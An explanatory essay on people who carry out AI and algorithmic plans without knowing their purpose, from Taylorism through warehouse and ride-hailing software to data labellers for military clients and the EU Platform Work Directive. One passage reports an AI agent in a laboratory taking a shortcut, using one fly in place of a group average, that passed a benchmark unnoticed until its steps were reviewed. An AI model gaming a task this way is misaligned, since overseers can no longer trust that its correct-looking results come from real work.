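# People who carry out AI plans without knowing their purpose

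## Carrying out a plan and overseeing it are different jobs

Automated systems often need people to do the physical or digital work in their plans. Warehouse software sends a picker to a shelf. A company that trains AI models pays strangers to label photographs. An AI agent, which pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser or a payment account, can now hire a person for an errand through an online marketplace. Much of this work comes with little more than an instruction. An executor is a person who carries out a task that someone or something else has planned, and the task's purpose is the larger aim it serves. When executors don't know the purpose, it is hard to say whether they could notice that a system was doing harm, or who should answer for the harm afterwards.

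A "human in the loop", a common reply to such worries, is a person who takes part at some point in an automated process, and that person may have either of two jobs. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, describes an arrangement in which a person "approves or completes parts of the system's work". The person who approves is a reviewer, who judges the system's output or action and can stop or change it, while the person who completes parts of the work is an executor. A company with a thousand executors and no reviewers could truthfully report that it has a thousand humans in the loop, even though none of them oversees the system.

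Even a careful formal treatment can blur the difference between carrying out a plan and overseeing it. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) model the process as a program that pauses at certain points, sends a question to a human and continues with the answer. If the human can halt the program but cannot otherwise change its output, they call the setup trivial monitoring. If the program sends one question that matters and then stops, with the human's answer as its output, they call it an endpoint action. If the program can send any number of such questions, they call it involved interaction, which they favour because more human input gives people more chances to catch problems and bring in their own values. This scheme measures the human's influence on the computation, which is different from oversight. Someone who photographs shop shelves all day for a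 stock-ordering program changes its output with every picture and would count as deeply involved, even if they had never seen an order the program placed. Chiodo and colleagues say that the human they have in mind is not the AI's "subordinate labourer", but many people who carry out AI plans are.

### What an executor may not know

An app might offer a courier a small fee to collect a sealed envelope from a print shop and hand it in at the front desk of an office building before nine. He can do this without knowing the purpose. The envelope could hold a job application, a court document, or blank paper sent to find out whether the person named on the front still works there.

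Even if the app tells him that it is a job application with a deadline, he still lacks the grounds, which are the system's reasons for choosing this action over another. For example, he doesn't know why the application goes by hand instead of by email, or why the system chose this print shop. He may also lack the whole plan. A second person might be photographing the side entrance that morning while a third rings the front desk, and none of the errands would look odd on its own. Finally, he may not know the identity of the requester, the party that posted the task. The account name on his phone could belong to a person, a company or an AI agent, and an agent acts for a principal, a person or organisation that the app may not name.

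A worker can have any of these without the others. An office junior sent out with an envelope by her employer of ten years knows who made the request and possibly nothing else. A volunteer who delivers leaflets for a charity knows the purpose but may not know why the organisers picked that street. The remedies also differ, since naming the requester takes one line on a screen but stating the grounds may be impossible.

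It also matters why the knowledge is missing. The requester may withhold the purpose, or it may get lost without anyone hiding it, through task splitting, the division of a plan among different people so that no part shows the whole. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper on how AI agents should hand tasks to other agents and to humans, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) recommend narrow sub-tasks because they are easier to match to someone who can do them and easier to verify afterwards. They also observe that a requester can more easily pass a task to less trusted parties if it needs little context, which suggests that the least trusted workers will tend to learn the least. An adversary can also use task splitting to hide an illicit aim, by breaking it into parts that look benign, so that the harm shows only when the results are combined. Tomašev and colleagues raise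 this as a difficulty for AI agents that screen incoming tasks, and a courier who handles only one envelope would find the harm about as hard to detect.

In other cases the purpose or the grounds are too complex to convey. Passi and Singh recount a test in which five cooperating AI agents had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Even with the full record, users often cannot work out why a system chose a tool or changed its strategy midway, and an agent's account of its reasons may be incomplete or wrong. In such a case, a requester who wanted to explain the grounds to the courier would have no short, reliable explanation to give him.

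Not knowing a plan's purpose is not a fault in itself. Most errands have dull purposes that the courier does not care to hear about. A firm with a trade secret may give each supplier only part of a recipe, and this harms nobody. In a blinded drug trial, the nurse knows the purpose of the trial but not which patients receive the drug and which the placebo, so her expectations cannot bias what she records. But in a well-run trial, somebody else has the list of who received what, watches the results and can stop the trial if patients come to harm. The courier cannot tell whether anyone oversees his errand in this way.

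### Planning and execution before software

Managers had workers follow plans without knowing the reasons behind them long before software could help. Taylor (1911), an American engineer, proposed in *The Principles of Scientific Management* that management should plan each workman's task at least a day ahead and, in most cases, give him written instructions on what to do, how to do it and how long to take. One type of man would plan and "an entirely different type" would execute. His best-known example is Schmidt, a labourer at the Bethlehem Steel Company. By Taylor's own figures, Schmidt's gang loaded about 12½ long tons of pig iron per man per day. Schmidt loaded 47½ tons once a man with a watch began telling him when to lift, walk and sit down, and his daily pay rose from $1.15 to $1.85. Schmidt could see what the work was for, since the iron went onto a railway car in front of him, but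 he didn't know why the target was 47 tons or why he should rest at one moment and not another. Taylor thought Schmidt could not have understood the reasons. He claimed that in almost all the mechanic arts, the man best suited to the work is incapable of understanding the science behind it, because he lacks the education or the mental capacity.

In 1974 the Marxist writer Harry Braverman, in *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, described the same programme as a transfer of control. He called its principle the separation of conception from execution. He preferred this to the more usual "mental and manual labour" because mental work can also be divided, with some people thinking out the steps and others following them. Production then works like a hand controlled by a "distant brain", and the lower ranks of supervisors often know as little as the workers. Braverman also cited evidence from Taylor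 against the claim about workers' capacity. Taylor told a committee of the House of Representatives that many workmen had the brains to develop such a science and lacked only the time and money. He also complained that a workman who found a quicker method would keep it as a trade secret. So a good part of the "science" began as the workers' own knowledge, which managers collected and gave back only as instructions. Braverman was a hostile reader and chose his quotations accordingly, but Taylor did say these things, and they are a reason to be somewhat wary whenever a planner says that the grounds for a plan are too complex to explain. Sometimes that is true, but sometimes explaining them would merely cost money or weaken control over the worker.

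### What oversight requires

Passi and Singh developed their account of oversight partly through fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers test how well AI agents perform ordinary scientific tasks. They argue that effective oversight has four components. The overseer needs adequate knowledge of what the system can do and where it fails, and sufficient observation of its actions, including the intermediate steps. Meaningful control is the ability to direct the system's behaviour, for instance by limiting its tools or its access to data. Timely intervention means pausing, redirecting or shutting down the system before errors compound. It depends on the other components, because a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

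A laboratory case shows why observation has to cover an agent's steps as well as its result. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with the light off, averaging first for each fly and then across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the answer fell within tolerance and the researchers' benchmark marked it as correct. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

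The courier has very little of any of this. He knows his trade and his town, but not what the system that sent him can do or how it tends to go wrong. He sees only one step of the plan. He controls how he carries out the errand, but has no say in what the system may do next or which tools it may use. He can intervene in time only by refusing or abandoning his own part, and the requester can then offer it to somebody else.

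He may not even think of refusing. Tomašev and colleagues use a term from organisation theory, the "zone of indifference", for the range of instructions that people carry out without much thought once they have accepted an authority. An instruction to deliver an envelope falls well within that range.

The laboratory is a narrow base for general claims about AI agents, and Passi and Singh studied users, not executors. But this arguably strengthens the case for executors, because the researchers had set the task, had the logs and knew the science, yet still found it hard to follow what an agent had done. The courier's one advantage is that he is in the building, where he may notice that the firm named on the envelope moved out last year, which no log would show.

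### Who answers for the result

Under the usual conditions for responsibility, as Andreas Matthias set them out in *The responsibility gap* (2004), a person is responsible for the harm an errand does only if they knew the particular facts surrounding the action and could choose freely among alternatives based on those facts. With an ordinary machine, someone generally meets these conditions. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the consequences, and if the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. This breaks down when a machine keeps learning during use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented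 this. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the conditions of responsibility.

Matthias looked for a responsibility gap among manufacturers, programmers and operators. An executor who does not know a plan's purpose may widen that gap, because the person who physically acted also lacked the facts. But the executor's ignorance does not create a gap by itself. If a human requester knowingly withheld a harmful purpose, the requester had the facts and made the choice. Criminal law covers people used in this way to commit crimes under the doctrine of the innocent agent. The situation is much closer to Matthias's case when the reasons for the plan lay inside a learned system and no human could have stated them. Even there, he concedes in a note that the manufacturer of a lift run by such a system might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning of the dangers. A company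 that lets an AI agent hire people and gives them no way to ask what the work is for might be responsible in a similar way.

Task splitting also leads to the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to an outcome that none of them seems to have brought it about, and outsiders struggle to reconstruct who did what. Responsibility may well exist, but in shares too small or obscure to assign with confidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, ascribing responsibility becomes harder as systems grow more complex. Tomašev and colleagues propose a contractual remedy for long chains of delegation. At certain points an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything downstream or halt and ask the human principal for fresh authority, and a permanent record would show who delegated what to whom. This might settle who pays,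 but the courier would still learn nothing from it before he sets out.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examined high-profile accidents with automated systems and the press coverage of them. It used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame despite having had little control over how the system behaved. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography. Passi and Singh see the same risk for people who use AI agents. OpenAI assured such users that "you're always in control" when it announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025.

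An executor is, if anything, more exposed to blame than a user, because front desk staff remember the courier and the courier's face is on camera. The same event can create both a responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone when nobody meets the conditions for responsibility but people blame the courier anyway.

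## Warehouses and ride-hailing, where the software holds the plan

Most people who take instructions from software know more than the courier with the envelope. They know the general purpose of their work, but not the plan or the reasons for it. A warehouse picker knows that she is collecting goods that customers have bought, but she can't tell why a particular shelf has arrived in front of her. A ride-hailing driver knows that he is taking somebody where they want to go, but he can't tell why the app offered this trip to him. When software does a supervisor's work of allocating tasks, setting the pace and evaluating results, it is usually called algorithmic management. Amazon's software revises its plan every minute, whereas Taylor's planners worked a day ahead.

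Tomašev and colleagues describe ride-hailing and logistics software as a current example of AI systems delegating work to people. They add that this delegation does not yet take the workers' welfare into account.

### One order, from shelf to van

Amazon's warehouses use random storage, which means new stock goes wherever there is room instead of being grouped by type. A single bin might hold office supplies, a hair dryer and a jigsaw puzzle, in an example from the trade journal AJOT. Workers called stowers put the stock away and choose the spot. NNBW's *A place for EVERYTHING*, a local business paper's report on the Amazon warehouse in Reno, Nevada, describes stowers putting each item into any space it would fit and recording the location with a hand scanner. Amazon says in a guide to its warehouse tours that software can now register the location without a scan. Either way, only the computer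 has a complete record of where things are.

Scattering the products means pickers walk less. If all the toothpaste were on one shelf, according to Quartz, a picker might be 10 feet or 100 yards away from it. With toothpaste in dozens of places, some is probably close by, but nobody can find it without the software.

*Algorithm for Robotic Picking in Amazon Fulfillment Centers* (Allgor, Cezik and Chen, 2023) describes how software plans the picking of orders at sites where robots carry the shelves. One system assigns each order to a warehouse and sets a time by which workers must pick it. A picking algorithm then schedules tens of minutes of work. It chooses which items to pick, which shelf unit each will come from and which workstation each unit will go to. The robots follow this schedule for one minute, then the algorithm runs again with the latest orders and may reassign anything that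 nobody has picked yet. It runs more than a thousand times a day.

In a warehouse with robots, the picker stands at a workstation on the edge of the robots' area. A robot brings a shelf unit, a screen shows her the item, and she moves it from its bin to a box. Another item from the same order may go to another picker at another time, so neither sees the customer's order. Warehouses without robots also split orders. According to the manufacturing site AllAboutLean, pickers there push carts along the shelves while a handheld scanner shows them where the next item is, and several may be working on the same parcel.

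The toothpaste and the puzzle come together at a wall of shelves where each incomplete order has its own space. They then go to a packer, who sees the whole shipment but not who it is for. A computer recommends a box size and a machine measures out the tape. Another machine applies the address label later, which Amazon says protects the customer's privacy. After a weight check, a sorter sends the parcel down a slide into a trailer. Which?'s *Amazon uncovered* used the codes on one British label to follow a parcel from Peterborough, where workers picked and packed it, through a sorting site at Redditch to Oxford for delivery. The van driver has the address but usually can't see what is in the box.

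The packer therefore doesn't see the customer, and the driver doesn't see the goods. The tasks are split with no illicit aim, and the split gives the customer some privacy. Much of this account comes from Amazon, which is a good source for the sequence of steps but a poor one for what the work is like.

### What drivers see before they accept

Ride-hailing drivers can turn a job down, but in the mid-2010s the app gave them little information on which to decide. Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, studied Uber drivers over nine months. When a request came in, a driver had about 15 seconds to accept it, without seeing the destination or what the trip would pay. If a long drive to the pick-up led to only a short ride, the driver bore the loss, and drivers who cancelled too often risked losing their accounts. Rosenblat and Stark concluded that Uber's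 hold on information gave it considerable control over drivers it described as independent.

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015), in *Working with Machines*, interviewed Uber and Lyft drivers and read their online forums. Even a rough idea of why the software assigned requests helped drivers. Those who understood that it favoured nearby cars could, for instance, choose where to wait or switch off the app when they didn't want a request. Others could not tell why they had received a request, and drivers used the forums to work out together how the system behaved.

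In 2022, Uber began showing drivers across much of the United States the expected pay and destination before they accepted a trip. Drivers can use this information to refuse trips that would lose them money, but they still don't know how the software calculated the price or why it offered them the trip.

A policy manager at Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing and delivery company, estimated that just under 30 percent of people on the platform work more than 40 hours a week (ERR News, *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?*, 2026). Bolt's system detects long stretches of work and sends reminders to take a break, but she said that in some cases the company cannot force people off the platform. A Eurofound report of November 2026, summarised in Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), found that over 40 percent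 of platform workers report intrusive surveillance, little autonomy and game-like incentives.

### What a worker on the spot can judge

Workers in both jobs can still use their judgement about what is in front of them. A picker can see that a bottle is leaking, a load is too heavy for one person or pallets are blocking a fire exit, and a driver can see ice on the road. The software may have no record of any of this, and Amazon's system depends on people who notice such things. Stowers decide what fits where, floor monitors clear the robots' area and reset robots when necessary, and another team checks that the stock is where the computer lists it.

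Pace is much harder to judge. Several of the constraints that Allgor and colleagues list could send shelf units to a picker faster. A group of orders may be close to its deadline. A separate system sets a target rate for each route out of the building. The wall of incomplete orders can fill up and delay the picking behind it, so the algorithm prioritizes finishing orders that workers have already started. It also spreads work across the building so that pickers don't stand idle. All of these look the same from the workstation. A picker can report that her back hurts, but she can't tell whether she is in a rush that will pass by three o'clock or somebody has permanently raised a target.

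It is just as hard for the picker to tell why a particular shelf came to her. A shelf may come from the far side of the building because it also holds four items for other customers. If she asked why, the answer might be out of date by the time she got it.

Even when workers can judge a danger, they may not be free to act on it, which makes them a weak safeguard. In *EU* (2026), Human Rights Watch reports that some gig workers it has interviewed in the United States and a dozen other countries felt pressured by bonuses and ratings to accept unsafe orders. It also cites a 2026 study by the Technical University of Dresden, which found that delivery riders in Germany averaged nearly one traffic accident a year, and about five in their first year on the job. These figures do not show how much the software contributed, since new riders also lack experience.

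### The employers' case for central planning

The best argument for leaving the plan with the software is that a good plan depends on information about thousands of orders at once. Amazon's older picking algorithm chose orders by deadline, then looked for an efficient way to collect them. Allgor's team began redesigning it in 2015 and sought much of the saving by picking more items each time a robot fetched a shelf unit. According to Allgor and colleagues, the new version cut the distance robots travel per item by 62 percent. Amazon therefore needed 31 percent fewer robots, which saved half a billion dollars. A picker who knew everything about her own customer's order could not have found these savings, because they come from combining that order with other people's.

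All three authors worked for Amazon, although the paper was peer-reviewed. Their figures are about robots and don't show whether people work faster or more safely. Amazon claims it automatically places fast-selling products at about waist height so that workers bend and reach less. In the same account, it says robots save up to fifteen seconds per item. Less bending is a plausible benefit, but showing that the whole system is safer would require injury rates, because the same software also controls how many items a person handles in an hour.

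Tomašev and colleagues, however, point to a growing literature that links algorithmic management to worse jobs, stress and health risks. Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* describes an OECD experiment in three German firms, which found that job quality improved when workers were consulted and that the productivity gains were preserved. Three firms are a small sample, but the result suggests that an employer can plan centrally and still inform workers about the system.

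### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, is a direct response to this kind of ignorance. Its preamble states that people under algorithmic management often do not know the reasons for decisions about them and cannot get an explanation or discuss those decisions with a person. The directive covers companies that organise paid work through a website or app, at a customer's request, using automated monitoring or decision-making. Most of its rights over algorithms apply to self-employed people as well as employees.

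Article 9 requires a platform to tell workers which of their data and actions it monitors, how, and for what purpose. For automated decisions, it must disclose the types of decision, the main factors used and the weight given to each. It must also disclose its grounds for restricting accounts or refusing payment. Workers get a concise version of this information by their first working day and before any change that affects their working conditions, and they can ask for a detailed one.

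Articles 10 and 11 require people to oversee the system and explain its decisions. At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how automated decisions affect its workers, with the involvement of their representatives. The staff who do this need the competence, training and authority to override the software, and the platform may not punish them for using that authority. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. A worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and can discuss the reasons with a contact person. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

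Employees get further protection under Article 12, which forbids platforms to use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. Self-employed workers don't have this right, but Article 5 presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work. A platform that disagrees has to prove otherwise.

The directive applies only to platform work, so it generally does not cover ordinary warehouse jobs. Yet algorithmic management is spreading well beyond platforms. Social Europe cites an EU survey of October 2026 in which 42 percent of small and mid-sized companies said they already used AI or algorithmic management. The European Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act that would extend some protections to conventional employment, and the responsible commissioner hoped the Commission would adopt the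 proposal in early December.

### How far member states had got

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to an EUobserver count that the Hungarian news site 444 reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). About ten more had finished consultations or published plans, and several others already had laws covering parts of the directive. In late November, Human Rights Watch had found three countries ready and eight, including Germany, without a published draft.

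The delay affects workers because a directive does not bind private employers until a country has put it into national law, as the law firm Freshfields explains about another late directive, on pay transparency. A driver in Germany could not yet rely on Article 11 against a platform. The Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million for its delay with a directive on whistle-blowers.

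A country could meet the deadline while changing little. In July, *Платформы довольны* (2026), on the Estonian business site dv.ee, reported that Estonia would adopt a minimal version, and quoted a Bolt manager who was pleased that drivers would continue as independent service providers. It also wrongly said that the final directive had dropped the presumption of employment, which is in Article 5. If Bolt's drivers do remain self-employed, the rule against undue pressure will not cover them, but an official at the economics ministry said that the bill would still give them a right to know how algorithms affect their tasks, pay and access to work.

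### Whether disclosure reveals the purpose

Suppose the courier from the print shop works for a platform in a country that has fully adopted the directive. He could ask why the app offered him the errand and how it set the fee. The contact person might tell him that he was the nearest courier available and that distance counts for more than ratings. Article 9 would not entitle him to learn what is in the envelope, who sent it or why. It requires a platform to disclose the aim of its monitoring, but no other aim. The platform itself may not know the sender's purpose, because a customer can book a delivery without explaining it.

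The directive's human oversight has a similar limit. The platform's reviewers can override automated decisions, but the directive only requires them to evaluate how those decisions affect workers. If the courier was fairly paid and had a safe route, but the envelope harmed the person who opened it, a reviewer could do everything Article 10 requires and find no fault.

This gap matters less to ride-hailing drivers, because they already know roughly what their work is for. They don't know why rides are priced and allocated as they are, and the directive gives them a way to ask. A warehouse picker with the same rights could find out whether somebody had raised her target. Explaining how software manages people therefore helps workers when the purpose of their work is ordinary and well known, but does little for them when a requester has hidden it.

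Article 20, one of the directive's less prominent provisions, might help the courier more. It requires platforms to give workers a way to contact each other privately and forbids the platforms to monitor what they say. The Uber and Lyft drivers whom Lee and colleagues studied had already used their forums to work out how parts of the system worked. Couriers with such a channel might discover that three of them had errands at the same office building that morning.

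## Data workers who were not told what they were building

Data workers collect, label and check the examples that AI systems learn from. Many work at home for a few cents a task. Pickers and drivers know roughly what their work is for, but data workers often don't. Someone drawing boxes around the cars in a photograph can't tell from the task whether the boxes will train a driverless car or a weapon.

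The companies that want the data often leave the hiring to suppliers. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, counted at least 30 companies that supply human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Workers hired this way may never be told who the client is or what the work is for.

### Zittrain's argument about small tasks

In *Ubiquitous Human Computing* (2008), the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain argued that small online tasks can keep people from judging the "moral valence" of their work. Someone who considers a career with a tobacco company knows what the company sells. A defence lawyer may have to help a guilty client, but she chose the profession and can point to its role in the legal system. People who unknowingly work for a cause they find repugnant don't have that reassurance.

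Zittrain already had a real case, in which spammers set up sites with free pornography and made visitors solve a captcha, the distorted word that websites use to keep out bots. The captcha came from another site where the spammers wanted to post comments, so each visitor who solved it was letting them post there.

A year later, Zittrain (2009), in *Work the new digital sweatshops*, imagined a government doing something similar. Iran's leaders could pay workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to compare photographs of demonstrators with the faces of all 72 million citizens. The workers would need to see only the faces. He put the cost at $17,000 per protester at the going rates, which is about a cent for every 40 faces.

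The same method can also serve a purpose that most people would support. *FOI Topics and Links of the Week*, a post by elisabeth (2010) on Zittrain's website, says that a group called The Extraordinaries, inspired by his nightmare scenario, used the method to look for missing people after the Haiti earthquake of January 2010, with mixed success. Someone comparing two faces could hardly tell whether the person in the photograph was missing or wanted.

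Something similar to the Iranian example has since happened in Russia. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024) is about NTechLab and Tevian, which supply software to Moscow's surveillance system. The system scans faces for matches with a watchlist. The EU sanctioned both companies in July 2023 for contributing to the detention of protesters. Both had posted tasks on Toloka, a platform owned by the Dutch arm of the Russian technology group Yandex. One task offered $0.50 for five photographs of the worker's face, and others involved drawing boxes around human bodies. The workers, in countries including India and Pakistan, were training the software and did not identify any protesters themselves.

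Toloka's workers could often see which company had posted a task, but they learned little about what it was for. One worker in India was concerned when he found out that his tasks for NTechLab might have contributed to political surveillance. He may well have seen the company's name, but it would have told him little if he had never heard of NTechLab. Toloka told the bureau that both companies had contracted with its Russian subsidiary, and that it does not cooperate with clients who use it for unethical purposes.

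### Labelling images for Project Maven

Project Maven was a US Defense Department programme to build AI that would help Air Force analysts sort thousands of hours of drone video and choose targets. Google worked on the software. According to The Intercept (2019), Google sent satellite images and labelling instructions in October 2017 to CrowdFlower, a crowd-work company that later became Figure Eight. Its workers labelled buildings, trees and other objects so that the software could learn to tell them apart. The work began to show results within about a month, as engineers improved the instructions. Leaked documents describe the goal as a system in which an official could click on a building and see everything associated with it, including people and vehicles.

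Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, told The Intercept that the workers did not know they were working for Google or for the military. He said customers could choose to show their names, but most stayed anonymous. A former worker said that people on the platform usually got a reason for a task, such as helping machines to recognise a certain product, but were not told which company would receive the data. A Maven labeller might therefore have read, accurately, that the task would teach a computer to recognise buildings, without learning that the work was for the military, which many people would care about most.

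The evidence for what the Maven labellers knew is fairly limited. It comes mainly from Pleskow, who was speaking at a trade show, and The Intercept does not say that any of the workers it quotes had labelled Maven images. Google referred The Intercept's later questions to Figure Eight, which did not respond. The labellers' pay is also unclear. The article says crowd-work sites pay as little as $1 an hour, but this is the low end for such sites in general, not a rate for Maven.

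The labellers' work was far removed from that of the military staff who approve machine-selected targets, and nobody had asked them to oversee anything. But unlike Google's own employees, they were in no position to object to the project.

### What Google's employees could do with the knowledge

In April 2018, more than 3,100 Google employees signed a petition demanding that the company stop helping the Pentagon with the project, as TechSpot's *Low-paid workers unknowingly helped Google build controversial AI for military drones* recounts. Several resigned. Executives had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, but internal documents showed Google expected it to grow to $250 million. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract, which was due to end in 2019. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then published ethical principles for the company's use of AI, according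 to AI Business (2019).

Gizmodo contrasted Google's employees with the gig workers, who "did not and could not know" what they were building. Google's employees could not have protested against the contract without knowing about it, but they also had the advantages of being relatively wealthy, sharing an employer and being able to address its chief executive directly. Figure Eight's workers were scattered across countries such as Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia, and nearly all crowd-work platforms treat their workers as contractors. If every labeller had received an email explaining Project Maven, some would probably have stopped, but it is hard to see how they could have ended the contract.

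Pleskow said in September 2018 that he knew of no discontent among the workers, although Google's part in Maven had been public for months. His statement doesn't show that they approved, because Figure Eight's role had attracted little attention and those who had labelled the images may never have connected the news with their own work.

The protest also came about six months after the labelling began, so it could affect the next contract but not undo the labelling already done. Google's change of course lasted until February 2025, when the company dropped a pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report on data workers in the United States by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, cites this reversal.

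### A worker who guessed the purpose

Crowd workers can occasionally work out what a task is for. In *Done Data Work?*, Krystal Kauffman (2026) describes labelling satellite and aerial images on Mechanical Turk for a requester called GeoHIVE. She had studied geology and enjoyed the work, which involved marking whales, nesting cranes and, in the Galapagos Islands, tortoises. Several years after GeoHIVE first appeared on the platform, it asked her to mark border crossings, with footpaths and lone tyre tracks in a desert as examples. Such tasks paid 25 to 65 cents for a set of 10 to 15 images.

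Kauffman finished a few sets and stopped because she suspected the data would help someone apprehend people. She and other workers then looked into GeoHIVE and found that it belonged to Maxar Intelligence, which had contracts with the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Defense. She never learned what the images were for and acknowledges that the project may have been a good one.

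She could act on her suspicion because the images hinted at their purpose and she could look up GeoHIVE by name. A Maven labeller who saw only rooftops and trees, from an anonymous customer, would have had much less evidence. Her refusal also had very little effect on GeoHIVE, which could leave the remaining images to other workers.

### Premise and the local errand

Premise Data, a San Francisco company, pays people through a phone app to gather information where they live, such as the price of a cup of coffee or the location of a health clinic. In June 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that the US military had paid the company millions. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, Premise had also pitched defence agencies on using its gig workers as unwitting intelligence gatherers in as many as 43 countries.

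Premise (2021) objected to the word "unwitting". It said that it tells contributors from the start that it will pay for their data, own it and market it, and that market research companies very rarely reveal the final customer. Premise also denied being a surveillance tool, saying that contributors gather only public information and never collect data on individuals. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks contributors did not know their data would be sold. But a person can know that somebody will buy a photograph without knowing that the buyer is an army, and may object only to selling it to an army.

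Premise's best evidence that its contributors can protect themselves comes from Yemen, where it was assessing damaged buildings with the United Nations. Contributors left a task undone, and when Premise asked why, they reported that the area was unsafe. Premise immediately halted the task. The contributors did act as a check here, but the danger was one they could see for themselves.

In 2019, Premise offered contributors in Ukraine money for photographs of fields and farms around Odessa and Kyiv. The photographs were for a research project with Defense Department funding. One field was next to a military checkpoint, and armed soldiers chased the contributor away, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Gig App Gathering Data for US Military, Others Prompts Safety Concerns*. Premise said it deleted the task as soon as it learned of the checkpoint.

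IAPP's *Data collection through mobile app raises safety concerns* (2022) reports that after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Premise's workers in Ukraine were accused of being Russian agents who used the app to help target strikes. The accusation fell on individual workers in the street, and a worker who did not know the client could not answer it convincingly.

### What data workers report now

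For their 2025 report, the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them between April and July. They tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through worker networks. People with grievances were probably more likely to respond, so the percentages may not hold for data workers in general.

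AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that 54 percent of respondents were concerned about surveillance by AI and 74 percent about disinformation. Their report gives no figure for how many knew who their client was or what their work would ultimately be used for. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), which covers a newer survey in Kenya, is about pay and working conditions.

The interviews suggest that data workers vary a great deal in how much they know about the purpose of their work. Kirn Gill II, who works for a supplier called Telus, knows that he is comparing two versions of Google's search algorithm. But a worker who uses Mechanical Turk, among other platforms, had labelled satellite images and still wondered what they were for. Another, from the platform Outlier, assumed that all such work would be used in warfare and policing. Workers who suspect everything they do have no way to tell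 which task they ought to refuse.

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a study of image labelling, describes an annotation company where only the founder could say anything about the client, and even she was vague. None of the annotators interviewed there could relate the terms "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence" to their work.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism returned to the subject in the Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), which is about Appen, an Australian data company with about a million workers. Appen won US military contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020. One, for $145,000, was connected with a spy plane, and two others mentioned Somali, a language with little ready-made data.

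Ismail, who left Somalia as a child, transcribed Somali recordings for Appen in a Kenyan refugee camp at various times between 2015 and 2018. One two-minute clip might have someone talking in a market, and the next might be about security in a city. Together, the clips never made a full story. He and his friends asked each other what the work was for but could not find out, and the platform hid even the project manager's name. The reporters say they did not establish that any of his clips went to the military. Appen did not respond to their requests for comment.

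Managers at Appen could also lack information about a project's purpose. All nine former managers the reporters interviewed said that the details of military projects were closely guarded. One, who ran teams of Somali workers, understood the technical aims but did not always know why a client wanted the data, so he could not always have told his workers. He generally thought of his military projects as peaceful, but one made him feel part of a war, and he couldn't get further answers about it. Braverman had described similar ignorance among lower-level supervisors in industry.

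The journalist Tatiana Dias reports in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (2026) that projects with no named client remain common. One project on Telus's platform, nicknamed "Spoofy Doo", paid Egyptians $50 to record videos that imitated security-camera footage. Another asked for photographs and short videos of people's identity documents and paid $25 in the United States, $9 in Brazil and $7 in India. Workers could not tell from either listing where the material would go.

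### Whether the reasons for secrecy hold up

Premise says it hides the final customer to keep the data objective. This is a good reason in some kinds of work, as it is in a blinded drug trial. A shopkeeper's neighbour might report prices differently if she knew that an aid agency would use them to set food allowances. The reason is weaker for labelling, because a tree should get the same label whoever the customer is, although workers who dislike a purpose might label carelessly. Experimenters can measure such effects by telling only some crowd workers what a task is for. Even where knowing the customer would bias the data, the company could name the customer after collecting it, or say beforehand that some of its clients are military.

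Premise's chief executive, Maury Blackman, later gave a court different reasons for secrecy. The company was suing a former employee, Alex Pompe, whom it accused of telling the Gates Foundation, a Premise client, about Premise's covert military and intelligence work. In an August 2023 declaration, reported by Jack Poulson, Blackman called the identity of the military and intelligence clients a closely guarded trade secret and said that disclosing it would cause the business incalculable harm. Objectivity may still have been one reason, but it wasn't the only one.

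Blackman also warned that disclosure could put workers at risk merely for having the app on their phones. He may well be right, given what happened in Ukraine. But if the client's identity can endanger a worker, she needs to know it before she installs the app. Secrecy protects her only as long as it holds, and by keeping the client secret, Premise has decided for her that the risk is acceptable.

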